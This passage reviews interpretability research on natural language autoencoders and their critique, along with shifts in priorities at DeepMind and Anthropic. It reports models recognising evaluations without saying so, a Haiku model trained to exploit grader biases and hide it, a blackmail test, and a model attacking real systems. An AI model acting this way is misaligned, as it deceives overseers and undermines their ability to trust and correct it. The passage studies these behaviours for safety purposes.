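This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised it for drifting from that style. They measured success as the share of the variation between activations that the reconstruction captures. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the share is 0.7. The share was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden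 code.

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA showed the model treating one user as a Russian speaker well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

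Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which served as a control. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The method also missed cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it openly.

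In another experiment, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the researchers had built the NLA from the altered model, so the verbaliser already had some knowledge of those biases in its weights, and part of what it wrote could have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation. NLAs trained at a later layer named individual biases but not the general idea behind them.

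The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Broad themes were correct more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for themes and confirm them by other means.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

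*Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that this criterion rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if it doesn't correctly explain what the activation does.

They imagine a description with two parts: that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to reconstruct the vector. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

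Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this argument. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this if the score measured closeness rather than truth. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved.

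The reconstructor lets researchers test a description on the model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description suggested that the model had planned this rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, replaced related words too, and reconstructed a vector from each version. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

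In a second test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had a weaker effect. This edit is more convincing than the one in the rhyme test because it doesn't name the new answer.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice. But they argue that the added vector may work like a new instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the original state was a "belief" about rewards. This distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the effect of such an edit, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether a model believed it was under test. A state that only tracked a benchmark's formatting would also differ between tests and ordinary use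 and respond to attempts to make the tests more realistic.

The proposed solution uses the same technique. A researcher edits only the part of a description that covers what the state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for that part. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. This test would take little effort, but as with activation patching, a successful edit could still work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

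### Two teams change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues say they now try to solve problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well, choose those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a project on models that recognise when someone is testing them. He says the search for near-complete understanding was useless in that project, but subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another worked.

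Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has long aimed to understand neural networks fully, and pursued this by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Investigators also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, such as when it attacked real computer systems.

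Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating activations into text has worked well enough for Anthropic to build production monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Both teams based their decisions on which work they judged would be useful soon, so neither decision shows that full decomposition is impossible.

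Others continue to pursue reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and lists Lucius Bushnaq, Chris Olah and Leo Gao among them. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook is much better than most researchers think. He re-examined InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed full of neurons that each had several unrelated jobs. Later improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He concludes that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study a network's own neurons without training a second network to untangle them.

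Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that neurons were sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. That could still be a substantial loss of ability, since a 5% rise in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the result holds for models with unpublished architectures.
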